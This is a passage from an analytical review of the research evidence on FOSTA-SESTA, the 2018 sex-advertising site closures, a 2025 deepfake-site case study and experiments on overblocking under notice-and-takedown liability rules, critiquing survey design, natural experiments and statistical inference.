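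The gap is larger than it looks, because the first column includes the survivors. Among respondents who were not survivors of force, fraud or coercion, about 33% reported more force or coercion and about 31% reported more client violence. Even in a random sample of 50, a result of 64% could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction, but the difference here is too large to be explained by chance alone. Small differences in the last column mean very little, because the groups are small. For example, the 24% who turned to street work are six people.

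A more serious problem is that the 40% who reported an increase in force or coercion were not all victims of it. Only 14% of all respondents said they had ever been a victim in the industry, so many of the 40% must have been describing failed attempts, or things they had seen or heard about. The 40% figure measures how dangerous the industry seemed to respondents, not the share of sex workers whom traffickers coerced after FOSTA.

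Part of the result also follows from how the survivor group was defined, because it included current victims as well as past ones. Someone whom a pimp first coerced in 2019 would count as a survivor and also report an increase in coercion. This could produce a gap even if people who had survived trafficking before 2018 were at no greater risk than anyone else. COYOTE RI would have had to ask when the coercion took place to determine whether they were at greater risk.

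The written answers help explain how losing a site could lead to trafficking. One woman wrote that before FOSTA she could pay her bills and screen her clients. Then she lost her clients and advertising, and "pimps were the only ones who promised me an out." They chose her clients and the services she had to offer. Exploiters also used housing to gain control. Of the 25 survivors who became homeless or lost stable housing, nine were offered housing by a pimp and twelve had to rely on someone who was trying to exploit them.

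Other survivors did not blame the law. One respondent who was abused by a pimp in her first year of sex work said that FOSTA had nothing to do with it and that she had been vulnerable because she was new and isolated. She became safer after she found a community of other sex workers, which fits the rest of the evidence. In the same survey, 43% of respondents said they were now less likely to give safety information to a newcomer, some because they feared that the police would treat them as pimps.

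### Survivors and organisations that supported the law

Organisations that work with survivors disagreed about FOSTA from the start. The Freedom Network, which COYOTE RI describes as the country's largest network of anti-trafficking agencies, opposed the bill because it put people at risk of prosecution for using the tools that kept them safe. Survivors Against SESTA (2018), a coalition formed to fight the law, argued that policing and isolation made people in the sex trade more vulnerable to violence and exploitation.

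The case for FOSTA comes mostly from lawsuits, testimony and campaign groups. The three women who sued Backpage, for example, wanted compensation from the site. Survivors like them had already suffered the main harm, and the question was whether anyone besides the trafficker would be held responsible. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) is disappointed with FOSTA but still wants websites to be liable.

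A few sex workers also saw benefits. Pina, a 37-year-old trans woman from Latin America whom Musto and colleagues interviewed, thought the closures would keep minors out of prostitution and make police entrapment less likely, but also that they stopped people from earning a living. The researchers also interviewed police, prosecutors and staff of anti-trafficking organisations, but all the interviewees they quote on FOSTA criticise it.

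Surveys of working sex workers could hardly have reached the people FOSTA-SESTA was most likely to help. COYOTE RI's 2022 survey was open only to people who had worked both before and after April 2018. This rule would have excluded a woman who escaped a trafficker in 2016 and never sold sex again, even if she valued the right to sue. It would also have excluded a teenager who was never recruited because advertising had become too difficult for traffickers. The absence of such people from the results is not evidence that they don't exist.

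The two groups of survivors may want compatible things. A survivor could want compensation from Backpage's owners and also want a warning list to stay online. The groups disagree mainly about the advertising sites themselves. Some survivors remember the sites as the place where a trafficker sold them, while others, like Lily, remember them as a way to work without a boss.

### Problems with the evidence

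All four surveys recruited through sex workers' organisations or social media, because there is no list of sex workers from which to draw a random sample. People who are angry about a law are more likely to answer a survey about it, especially when the organisers share their view. COYOTE RI's *After Fosta, It's like Hunger Games on Sex Workers* calls FOSTA "a hate crime", and its *Academic Research & Sex Work Policy* lists a brief the group prepared for the appeal against the law. Blunt and Wolf recommend repeal. They paid for their study themselves, with some help from their clients, according to WHYY's *FOSTA-SESTA was supposed to thwart sex trafficking. Instead, it's sparked a movement*. None of this shows that the researchers misreported the answers. COYOTE RI has deposited its 2018 data in Brown University's digital repository.

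Online recruitment may also have missed some of the people who were harmed most, because someone who had lost her phone, her home or her contact with other sex workers was unlikely to see a link on Twitter. It is therefore hard to say whether the surveys overstate or understate the average harm.

Jones (2022), in *FOSTA*, relied less on activists, sending direct messages to 109 transmasculine and non-binary escorts on advertising sites and social media and interviewing 34 of them in eight countries. Jones asked them about their work in general, and most of those who discussed FOSTA brought it up unprompted. This is good evidence that the law mattered to them, though Jones also supports repeal and could reach only people who were still online.

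Wording is a particular weakness of COYOTE RI's 2018 questionnaire, *Sex Work in the US After FOSTA, April 2018*. One question, "How long after backpage closed did you observe a change in your income?", assumes that income changed. Another asked whether anyone had tried to "threaten, exploit, or get freebies" since the law, so a yes could mean that a client had asked for a discount or pulled a knife. COYOTE RI reports that 65% answered yes. It asked about violence since FOSTA but not before. The question on screening was better because it covered both periods.

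Blunt and Wolf asked about violence in both periods but misreported the answers. Their table shows that 36% of the online group had experienced violence before April 2018 and 33.8% had experienced it since. In the text, they describe the 33.8% as people reporting an increase in violence. Elsewhere they put the increase at 36%, which is the table's figure for the earlier period. The table's figures could still be consistent with an increase, since the later period was much shorter, but people also remember recent events better. Headlines such as The Daily Dot's *SESTA-FOSTA is 'detrimental' to sex workers' safety, study confirms* made the findings sound much firmer than they were.

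Memory is a bigger problem in the later surveys. In 2022, respondents had to recall how many warning lists they had used four years earlier, and the pandemic had disrupted their work in between. For many questions, respondents also had to judge causes, such as whether FOSTA had made them homeless. A respondent may know that she lost her home after her income fell, but not how much of the fall was due to the law.

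Claims about who suffered most need similar care. In the 2022 survey, 40% of respondents of colour said FOSTA had made their housing unstable, against 28% of all respondents. Fight for the Future misstates this finding, writing that 40% of people of colour "are more likely to experience unstable housing". Majic and colleagues expected platforms to remove non-white, transgender and disabled people more often but found no significant difference. Disabled people who lost a platform were less likely than others to report a fall in income (69% against 88%), perhaps because they earned little to begin with. Non-Black people of colour were more likely than white or Black respondents to feel anxious, watched or less safe after losing access.

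None of the surveys had a proper comparison group. The street-based workers in Massachusetts come closest, because they rarely used the internet for work. If losing websites caused the economic harm, fewer of them should have reported it than online workers, and fewer did (19%, compared with 72.5%). But the two groups differed in many other ways, and Blunt and Wolf call the street results "largely inconclusive" because the group was small and many answers were missing.

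### Separating FOSTA from Backpage

The surveys can't separate most of FOSTA's effects from those of the Backpage seizure. In its first questionnaire, COYOTE RI asked about income after Backpage closed but about clients after FOSTA passed. Blunt and Wolf avoided this inconsistency by asking about life before and after April 2018. They also warn of "over attribution", because many respondents wrongly believed that FOSTA had shut down Backpage, or blamed the law for account bans that platforms had been imposing for years. Some of the payment account freezes they describe happened in 2015 or earlier.

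An older survey shows that closing a site can cause harm even without a new liability law. After the FBI seized MyRedBook in 2014, sex workers' advocates interviewed 44 street-based workers in and around Sacramento. COYOTE RI reports that 18% of them, or about eight people, had recently moved to the street because they had lost their advertising sites. Lily's story also involves a site that was shut down, Backpage. These accounts are strong evidence that online advertising can protect people, but we can learn little from them about how companies respond to liability, because prosecutors shut both sites.

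Changes that people made out of fear of the law are easier to attribute to FOSTA. Among the 302 people who told Majic and colleagues how they had responded to the law, 42% had increased their privacy precautions, 32.5% had stopped taking part in some online forums, and 16% had changed nothing. In COYOTE RI's 2022 survey, 58% said FOSTA had kept them out of online forums. Individuals also overblocked their own content, much as websites had done. One escort removed a page on her own website about friends she worked with because she feared that prosecutors might call it trafficking. Nobody had ordered her to remove it, and the seizure of Backpage gave her no reason to.

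### Harm that police records miss

Police data omit crimes that go unreported, and in the 2022 survey, 70% said FOSTA had made them less likely to report an assault at work. Half said the same about reporting a client who showed them images of child sexual abuse. Only 12 respondents had reported a work-related crime since the law passed, and seven of them said the police could not get evidence from advertising sites because the sites had moved overseas. Twelve people are too few to support COYOTE RI's conclusion that FOSTA impedes at least half of such investigations, but the small number is itself evidence that sex workers rarely go to the police.

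One respondent to the 2018 survey said she went home with a new client because she could not live on her regular clients alone and found it hard to screen new ones. Four other men were waiting, and all five raped her. She did not go to hospital and told only other sex workers, to help them avoid the man, so the attack would not appear in crime figures.

Surveys also record harms that are not crimes or that police do not count, such as accepting a client who seems dangerous, losing a flat or giving up a warning list. If fewer people report assaults, police-recorded violence can fall while actual violence rises. Homicide figures are much less affected because police usually learn of killings, but most of the violence that respondents described was not fatal.

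## Natural experiments on advertising, violence and trafficking

Economists have tried to find out from police records whether violence rose across a whole city after a website closed, which surveys cannot show. These records include people no survey reached. The studies are natural experiments, which use an event outside the researchers' control, such as a site opening or closing, to compare places the event affected more with places it affected less.

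The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that killings of women fall from 20 a year to 15 in one city after a site opens there, and from 20 to 18 in a similar city without the site. Killings in the first city fell by five, but a fall of two might have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the site is three fewer killings a year. This method removes fixed differences between the cities and any trend they share. It gives the wrong answer if something else that affects killings changed in the first city at the same time, or if killings were already following different trends in the two cities.

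### The opening of Craigslist's erotic services section

Craigslist launched a section for erotic services in 2002 and added it to different cities' pages at different times. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist’s Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, used these differences in timing to compare cities. They estimate that the section probably reduced female homicides by 12–18% and reported rapes of women by 7–9%. They suggest that this happened because more sex workers met clients indoors, screened them better and found suitable ones more easily.

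The estimates changed considerably between drafts. The 2017 working paper, whose abstract Econlib (2018) quotes, estimated that homicides fell by 17.4% and reported "modest evidence" of a fall in rapes. Conference slides titled *Craigslist’s Effect on Violence Against Women* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2017) gave a range of 1–17% for homicides and described the rape estimates as imprecise. *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* (Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat, 2019) reports that a 2019 draft lowered the homicide figure to 10% and dropped the section on rape. Every version found a fall in homicides, but the size of the fall evidently depends on choices about data and method.

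Because the site opened in different cities at different times, a standard regression uses cities that already have it as a comparison for cities about to get it. If the site's effect grows over time, the early cities are still changing, which distorts the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues devote a section of the published article to this bias. The section also covers matrix completion, which uses data from places and months without the site to predict what each city's homicide rate would have been without it, and falsification tests, which check for effects where there should be none.

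The estimated 10% fall in female homicides is surprisingly large. The sample cities had 1,754 female homicides in 2001, according to a later draft quoted in COYOTE RI's *Exploring “Craigslist’s Effect on Violence Against Women” January 2019* (2019), so the estimate implies about 175 fewer a year. But the writer Bass, in *Craigslists erotic services site appears to have reduced female homicide rates*, reports that only 2.7% of female homicides in the United States involve prostitutes. At that rate, the sample cities would have had about 47 such killings in 2001, and preventing all of them could not produce the estimated fall.

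Cunningham answered, in a ThinkProgress interview quoted on dotat.at, that sex workers probably make up a huge share of female homicide victims. He also suggested that some women might have escaped violent partners by taking up sex work and moving out. If the site had halved sex workers' risk and affected nobody else, sex workers would have to account for 24–36% of female victims to produce the published estimate. The true share could be well above 2.7%, because police may not know or record that a victim sold sex, but 24% is about nine times that figure.

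The fullest published criticism is by Feifer and colleagues, in a journal on sexual exploitation. They did not check the study's calculations. They first objected that the study had not accounted for other causes of the fall in female homicides. Difference-in-differences already removes causes that affected all cities equally, which weakens the objection, but it would still matter if homicides were falling for other reasons in the cities that got the section first. Zeng, Smith and Danaher note in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* that the section opened first on the west coast and in the largest eastern cities.

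Feifer and colleagues made a stronger criticism when they noted that no reliable data exist on killings of sex workers, so the study could not show that sex workers in particular became safer. They also objected that the draft offered no evidence for its explanations, and that it treated a lower murder rate as "safety" when sex workers suffer many other kinds of violence. The published article is more careful on some of these points. The 2019 draft was titled "Craigslist Reduced Violence Against Women", while the final title is a question and the abstract presents the explanations as hypotheses. The article also appeared in a peer-reviewed economics journal, which resolves the critics' complaint that nobody had reviewed the study.

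In *Negotiated Safety?*, Tjaden and Makin (2024) compared measures of public interest in Backpage with female homicide rates in 120 urban areas between 2004 and 2018, and found lower homicide rates where interest was greater. This agrees with the Craigslist result but adds only modest support. Craigslist decided when to open its section in each city, whereas interest in Backpage could change for many local reasons, and a regression can adjust only for those the researchers measured.

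### The closures of 2018 and the move offshore

Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, studied the opposite event, the loss of Craigslist's personals and Backpage within two weeks of each other. Both closures affected the whole country, which left no unaffected cities for comparison. The researchers instead measured how heavily each of 153 cities had relied on the two sites, because any effect on crime should have been largest where use was heaviest. Before the closures, the number of sex advertisements per 100,000 residents ranged from about 430 a month to more than 37,000, with the highest figures mostly in tourist and convention cities.

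They first tested the method on the growth of rival sites, which had obviously happened. A data company supplied daily counts of advertisements on 14 sites from November 2017 to October 2018. Advertising on the rivals grew faster in cities that relied on Backpage and Craigslist, but only after the closures. By October, the rivals had gained 0.73 advertisements for every one that had disappeared.

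More than 75% of that increase went to sites based outside the United States. Some companies also moved abroad. Doublelist changed its registration from a US address to one in Paris in March 2018, and Tryst moved from the United States to Britain in August. Users could easily find the replacements because nearly all of them appeared in Google's top 20 results for searches such as "Backpage alternative site".

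Zeng and colleagues write that total advertising returned to near its old level within six months, but other figures suggest a less complete recovery. They report in their 2021 draft that visits to the ten most popular sites were back to about half their earlier level after one month and 64% after six, though this leaves out smaller sites that had probably gained visitors. The count of advertisements may also overstate the recovery, because someone who once posted only on Backpage might now post the same text on three sites. That would fit with sex workers' complaints that advertising had become more expensive.

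The move offshore matters when judging both the law and the closures, because much of the business went to companies that American courts and police could not easily reach. A lawful American service such as Pounced.org faced the legal risk but did not have the same reason to move.

### What the crime figures can rule out

Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on reported trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, female homicides or reported rapes. The police figures came from the FBI, and the trafficking figures came from a database that combines reports from charities, police and the news. Both covered 2017 and 2018, including nine months after the closures.

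A result of "no significant effect" may mean that the effect was small, or that the data were too noisy to reveal a large one. A rough 95% range for each outcome, calculated from the study's standard errors, shows how large an effect could have gone unnoticed.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trafficking cases | −2.5% | −33% to +28% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +12.5% |
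| Female homicides | −1.6% | −23% to +20% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −3.5% to +7.5% |

Zeng and colleagues call these "precisely estimated null results", which is a fair description of the result for rape but not of the results for homicide and trafficking. If the closures had completely undone the benefit that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Craigslist, homicides would have risen by 14–22% and reported rapes by about 8–10%. The data are compatible with most of the range for homicide but narrowly rule out the increase in rapes. The study is therefore decent evidence against a full reversal for rape but provides little evidence about whether there was a full reversal for homicide.

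The homicide estimate also depends on which cities are included. The main analysis leaves out cities with fewer than 100,000 people. When Zeng and colleagues lowered the limit to 50,000 in their draft, the estimate changed from a 1.6% fall to an 8.5% rise. The rise was not statistically significant. They attribute it to small cities where the monthly count is usually zero and occasionally one, and counts that low provide little information.

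The trafficking counts are even weaker. The average city recorded about one case per million residents a month, and 55 of the 146 cities with usable data recorded none in two years. A single police operation can dominate the figures. An FBI sting in October 2017 raised the count so far above normal that the researchers excluded that month.

Reported cases also depend on how hard people look and what they can find. About three-quarters of the public's reports of suspected child sex trafficking to the national clearinghouse had involved Backpage. After it closed, police had more trouble getting evidence. If trafficking rose by 20% in the cities that had relied most on Backpage, while the share of cases that came to light there fell by a sixth, the number of reported cases would not change. Reported cases could also rise while trafficking declined, if publicity about the new law led to more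 reports.

Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, reads the study as finding essentially no benefits from the law, which goes further than the evidence. In the 2021 draft, the researchers state that they were evaluating the two closures, not FOSTA as a whole. The study's range also includes a fall in trafficking of a quarter. And because the method compares cities, it cannot detect an effect that was the same in all of them, as it would be if FOSTA had frightened traffickers everywhere equally.

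### Prices and the supply of minors

Because trafficking is so hard to count, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, looks at prices instead. The paper is a conference draft marked as not for citation, so its figures are provisional, but it is the main quantitative evidence that FOSTA may have done what Congress intended.

The researchers collected client reviews posted on Erotic Monkey, an escort review site, between July 2017 and December 2018. Their main analysis covers 4,730 reviews of 1,838 people. Each review gives an hourly price and the person's age band, the youngest being 18–24. Prices for the youngest group and for older people moved together until Congress passed the law in March 2018. Prices for the youngest group then rose by 7–17% relative to prices for older people, depending on the method. Three of the eight estimates from the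 more flexible machine-learning method were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

If fewer minors were for sale and demand stayed the same, the price of those remaining should rise. Clients who could no longer find a minor might also turn to the youngest adults and push up their prices. Zeng, Chen and colleagues argue that in either case, the most likely explanation is that the supply of minors shrank. They also found that two advertising sites, Slixa and Adultsearch, added anti-trafficking notices in the months after the law passed. This suggests that liability made at least some sites more attentive to the problem, though a notice does not verify who is in the advertisement.

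The inference depends on several assumptions, the most doubtful of which concerns age. The site does not allow anyone to be listed as under 18, so the researchers assumed that minors would be in the 18–24 band. They first used people whom every reviewer had placed in that band. They then wrote an algorithm to estimate each person's year of birth from reviews posted at other times, some as late as 2023. Someone whom clients still place in the youngest band years later was probably very young in 2017, but she may just look young. The researchers had no true ages to check the result against.

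The study also assumed that the law did not affect adults' prices differently by age. The younger group's prices can rise relative to the older group's simply because the older group charges less, even if the number of minors does not change. Many sex workers reported cutting their rates after 2018. If older workers lost more clients than younger ones and cut their rates more, the study would find the same pattern.

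The sample may have changed too. The Erotic Review, then the dominant review site, blocked American visitors in April 2018, and searches for Erotic Monkey rose. New reviewers may have had different tastes and budgets. The researchers adjusted for ethnicity, services offered and other listed characteristics, but could not adjust for who wrote the reviews. They report similar results from The Erotic Review's own data, although the block left a large gap in that data after the law passed.

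Even if the supply of minors did shrink, the price rise doesn't show by how much. A 14% rise implies roughly 14% fewer transactions if buyers purchase 1% less for each 1% increase in price, but only about 1.4% fewer if they purchase 0.1% less. Prices for the youngest group also provide no information about most adults coerced into selling sex, who are trafficking victims too.

This result does not contradict the study of the closures, because a 14% fall in trafficking would be far too small to stand out in the case counts. On present evidence, a modest reduction in the sale of minors is possible, but these data cannot settle the matter for either supporters or critics of FOSTA.

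### A second test with deepfake sites

Events in 2025 were another test of whether people leave an illicit market when a law passes and its main site closes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them after a complaint. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake pornography of real people, shut down after losing a service provider it needed.

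Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without the two events. For each deepfake section, they took a weighted average of activity in other pornographic sections of the same site that had followed the same path before the law passed, and used it as the forecast.

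All three sites became busier than forecast. On one unnamed site, the deepfake section gained 737 posts a week and 111 newly active contributors. On a second unnamed site, the AI-generated category gained 103 posts a week, while categories for celebrities and for other fakes showed no significant change. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, a section for sexual requests gained about 3,300 posts a week. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts there and found that 86% were requests for deepfakes, often of the user's girlfriend, classmate or colleague.

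Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare this with the movement of sex advertising in 2018. The two cases are similar, but displacement may explain only part of the growth. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts in total, or roughly 130 a week if spread evenly over its seven years. The first site alone gained more than five times that weekly average. AI image tools were also improving throughout 2025, which would increase posting in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison.

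The timing of other events also complicates the results. Activity on the first site began to rise in March, around when British online safety rules required sites to assess their risks, and 4chan was offline for much of April. Platforms also had until May 2026 to set up the removal process, so the study tested people's reaction to the law's passage rather than its enforcement. It shows that a new law and the loss of one large site did not reduce activity elsewhere, but it does not show that a working removal system would fail.

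Research on piracy suggests that users are less likely to move to other sites when many are blocked at once. When courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, users moved to other sites and did not buy more films. When British courts ordered providers to block 19 sites at once, and later more than 50 others, piracy fell and legal viewing rose. Zeng, Danaher and Smith propose considering similar blocking for sex advertising, but acknowledge that it might not work the same way. It would make replacement sites harder to find, but it would also remove access to the blocked sites' lawful pages, so broader enforcement could increase overblocking.

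### Why closing a site need not undo the effect of opening it

Before FOSTA passed, opponents argued from the Craigslist result that if opening a site had saved lives, closing one might lead to more deaths. *Would Shutting Down Backpage Reduce Violence Against Women?* (Levy, 2017), a guest post on Goldman's blog, cited the study as support for sex workers' claim that online marketplaces protected them. Feifer and colleagues objected that people used the internet very differently a decade after the study period, and the evidence from 2018 supports that objection.

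The alternative for many sex workers was the street when Craigslist's section opened, but by the time it and Backpage closed in 2018, it was usually another website. Sex workers also kept what they had learned in between, including how to screen clients, the phone numbers of regulars, and which colleagues to ask about other sites.

The two events also affected different groups. In earlier research with Todd Kendall, Cunningham found that most people who advertised sex online were new to the market rather than from the street, although many of those in their thirties and forties had worked on the street before. People who began by advertising online have no street work to return to if the site closes. They might change sites, earn less or stop selling sex, and none of these would reverse the original move indoors.

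By October 2018, about 27% of the lost advertising had not reappeared. If closing the sites would have raised homicides by 14–22% if none of it had reappeared, and the harm was proportional to the missing advertisements, the rise by then would have been about 4–6%, too small for the study to detect. It is therefore possible that Craigslist made women safer in the 2000s and that the 2018 closures made some women less safe without visibly changing the national figures.

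### City averages and personal harm

Many sex workers reported more violence after April 2018, but crime figures barely changed, partly because sex workers are a small share of any city's population and police figures do not record which victims sold sex.

At the average rate in the study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, a city of 500,000 people would record about 640 rapes a year. If its sex workers suffered 30 rapes a year before the closures and 60 afterwards (both invented figures), and reported one in five, the number reported would rise from six to twelve. That would increase the city's total by less than 1%. If victims also became half as likely to go to the police, as the surveys suggest some did, the number reported would stay at six even though the number of rapes had doubled.

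The study measured only rape and homicide, so its figures would not include most of the harms described in the surveys, such as threats, beatings and lost housing. Comparing cities also misses losses that affected sex workers everywhere, such as the closure of a national list of violent clients.

The crime data still limit what we can conclude from the surveys. If the closures had caused a large increase in rape across the cities that relied on Backpage, and victims had reported it at the usual rate, Zeng and colleagues should have found it.

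The recovery figures do not measure overblocking either, because they count only advertisements for commercial sex. Offshore companies could earn money by replacing the advertisements, but they had much less reason to replace free forums or warning lists.

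## Experiments and audits under other liability rules

Researchers can measure overblocking directly if they know in advance that the material is lawful. Several have posted a harmless text, complained about it under an invented name and checked whether the service removed it. These tests involve notice and takedown, under which a service keeps its legal protection by removing content after a complaint. This rule is gentler than FOSTA in one respect, because a service that acts on every complaint can be fairly sure it is protected. But it also makes it easy for the service not to check whether a complaint is true.

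### Complaints about lawful texts

*How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace* (Ahlert, Marsden and Yung, 2004) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers put a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one hosted by a large British internet provider and the other by a large American one. They then complained to both providers on behalf of the nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. In *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (2004), Ahlert recalls that the British provider took the site down almost immediately, while the American provider replied with detailed questions.

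The providers worked under different laws. An EU directive protected hosts that acted "expeditiously" once they knew of apparently illegal content, but it set no standard for complaints and gave the customer no right of reply. US copyright law requires complainants to identify the material and act in good faith, and it lets the customer file a counter-notice, a formal reply stating that the material was lawful and should be restored. The Oxford team concluded that the American rule made it much harder to take down a website. One provider per country is too few to show that, since the two companies may have had different habits. Nas (2004) adds in *The Multatuli Project* that nobody at the American provider seemed to have looked at the page. The provider might have removed Mill's text too if the researchers had been willing to make the false declaration it requested.

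Nas ran a larger test that year for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group. She posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch authors, and stated on the page that it was in the public domain. A fictitious legal adviser with a Hotmail address then complained to ten Dutch providers. Seven removed the text. One did so within three hours, telling the customer that the infringement was a fact. Another, unasked, sent the complainant the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth.

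Of the three providers that left the text up, only XS4ALL checked the copyright and explained that the author had been dead for more than a century. It had spent years in court resisting copyright claims by the Church of Scientology. A second provider doubted that the complainant's society existed, and the third never dealt with the complaint.

The Indian government issued rules in April 2011 that covered many more kinds of content. They required online services to disable prohibited material within 36 hours of learning about it. The prohibited categories included anything "disparaging" or "grossly harmful", terms the rules did not define. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, a study for the Centre for Internet and Society, Dara (2011) sent flawed complaints to seven prominent services, and six removed more than they needed to.

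| Test | Services that received a complaint | Services that removed the material |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2003 | 2 | 1 |
| Netherlands, 2004 | 10 | 7 |
| India, 2011 | 7 | 6 |

The Indian service that refused had received the least plausible complaint. Dara had argued that a product description for nappies could "harm minors in any way", because a nappy left on too long causes a rash. The company's lawyers rejected this and threatened to sue him. A news site removed two reader comments about student protests, one of which Dara had written himself to say that students should not resort to violence. His complaint made ten separate allegations, from defamation to hatefulness. Twelve days after sending it, he saw that both comments were gone, but the site never told him which allegations it had accepted.

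Some of Dara's complaints were less plainly false than a claim to own Mill. One asked a search engine to remove links to online gambling and cited two Indian gambling statutes. The Centre for Internet & Society's *Indian Intermediary* notes that opponents challenged the 2011 rules in the Supreme Court in 2015. *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech in India* (Gupta, 2025) explains that by 2025 the main dispute was over the government's own orders. Dara's results therefore describe the 2011 rules, not Indian practice today.

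The samples are small. Even if the ten Dutch providers had been a random sample, seven removals would be compatible with a true removal rate from about 35% to 93%. The invented Dutch customer also never answered the providers' messages. One company gave him 28 hours to say that he had permission, and removed the text only when he didn't reply. If he had claimed permission, the company planned to send the complainant to the police or the courts. Nas expected most real customers to reply or take the material down themselves, so her figure measures how often providers remove text that nobody defends.

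A more basic limitation is that no test included a service that faced no liability. The tests therefore show that lawful material was easy to get removed under these rules, but not how much of the removal was due to the law. A company that earns almost nothing from a customer's home page might delete it after any complaint, simply to save staff time.

### Copyright complaints in practice

Test complaints are false by design, so they cannot be used to estimate how many real complaints are mistaken. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) investigated this for US copyright law in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, using Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies voluntarily send copies of the complaints they receive. The notices from May to October 2013 contained more than 108 million requests, most of them for Google to remove a single link from its search results.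 The researchers and a team of law students checked a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand.

They found that 28.4% of the requests raised clear questions about their validity, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. About 15.4% had problems meeting the law's requirements, such as adequately identifying the work. Another 7.3% might have concerned fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. In 4.2% of cases, the material was plainly not the work the complainant named. For example, one request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*.

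A questionable request may still be justified, since a complaint that fails to identify a film properly can still target a pirated copy of it. The 4.2% is firmer evidence of error, and across the whole archive it would amount to about 4.5 million requests in six months. Some errors harm nobody. One enforcement company sent more than 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had closed the year before, and removing those links would block nothing. But the researchers probably missed other errors, because in 26% of cases they could no longer see the material and assumed the complaint was valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

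In a separate sample of more than 1,700 requests to Google's image search, 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests, all on improper grounds. Without that sender, the figure was 36.8%, still higher than in the main sample. The image requests came mostly from individuals and small businesses rather than automated systems, so automation was not the only source of bad complaints.

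Bad complaints cause overblocking only if the service acts on them. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) quote figures from Urban and colleagues' updated study, in which 70.3% of requests were questionable and Google removed 58.8% of the links. They conclude that providers do not sort good complaints from bad, but these two percentages alone do not show that. If both describe the same requests, and Google removed every link in the 29.7% that were not questionable, the remaining removals would be 29.1% of the total. Google would therefore have granted at least two-fifths of the questionable requests, but it may have rejected as many as three-fifths.

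Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of complaints. Most services said they removed material when they were unsure, and four removed everything anyone complained about. One service described rejecting a false complaint as "betting the company". Damages for copyright infringement can reach $150,000 per work, while the sender of an abusive complaint owes only the losses the victim can prove. But services with loyal user communities and a manageable number of complaints were more willing to resist, and some asked senders to withdraw their complaints.

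The counter-notice did little to correct mistakes. Only one respondent received more than a handful a year, and some large services that handled thousands of complaints received none. Users feared having to fight a media company in court, and a service that received a counter-notice had to wait at least ten business days before restoring the material. People also abused counter-notices. One copyright owner who had sent Google almost 9,000 complaints received seven counter-notices in two years, five of them from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites that expected never to be sued.

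More than 99% of the notices in the archive went to Google, and Urban and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to other companies. Google helped fund the research and stood to benefit from evidence that copyright complaints were unreliable. The researchers state that no funder directed the work or reviewed the results before publication. Their published coding rules are a better reason to trust the figures, because they mostly gave complainants the benefit of the doubt.

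Kristofer Erickson and Martin Kretschmer's study of parodies suggests that changing the law on users' rights may not be enough to prevent overblocking. According to Fiala and Husovec, the study found that removals depended on what the copyright owners wanted and did not respond to changes in whether copyright law permitted the parodies. If services do not examine whether a parody is lawful, making more parodies lawful will not keep them online.

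### Fines for leaving up hate speech

Germany's network enforcement law (NetzDG) threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they did not systematically remove certain kinds of content within 24 hours, according to Fiala and Husovec. The size of the fine and the short deadline encourage removal. The word "systematically" weakens that incentive because it ties the penalty to a platform's general performance rather than to each mistake. A platform with a sound procedure could leave up one doubtful post without risking the fine, whereas a copyright claim can arise from a single file.

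In 2022, Fiala and Husovec described the evidence on hate speech enforcement as only anecdotal, in contrast to the many studies of copyright. The effect of a law like Germany's NetzDG is also hard to measure, because platforms delete insults, spam and off-topic remarks under their own rules in every country. If researchers collected 1,000 deleted comments and lawyers found that 950 were legal, this would show that platforms delete a great deal of lawful speech, but most of the 950 might have been deleted without the law. To isolate the law's effect, the researchers would have to compare deletions before and after it, or between Germany and a similar country without such a law. A low rate of removal after complaints could be equally misleading, because a platform might have deleted the doubtful posts under its own rules before anyone complained.

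### An appeal that the provider pays for

Fiala and Husovec tested a remedy in a laboratory at Tilburg University, where 148 students played a game without being told that it represented content moderation. In each round, a "provider" had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, while a "creator" had 30 seconds to study it. Half of the mazes were solvable. Answering yes represented taking content down, so a yes about an unsolvable maze was a wrongful removal.

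Both players started each round with 10 tokens. A takedown cost the creator 4 tokens and the provider nothing, even if it was wrong. Each time the provider wrongly left something up, its chance of losing all its earnings from a set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. A provider who was guessing would therefore lose about 2.5 tokens on average by leaving an item up (half of 10% of 50 tokens) and could avoid that loss by taking it down. The creator could pay 2 tokens to object, but the objection had only a one-in-four chance of taking effect. When it did, the provider had to reverse the decision or lose 1 token.

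About half of the students later played a version with an independent appeal body. A creator whose objection had failed could appeal for 5 tokens. If the appeal succeeded, the body reversed the takedown and the provider paid the creator 8 tokens in compensation. The fee was higher than the 4 tokens at stake, but the compensation more than covered it.

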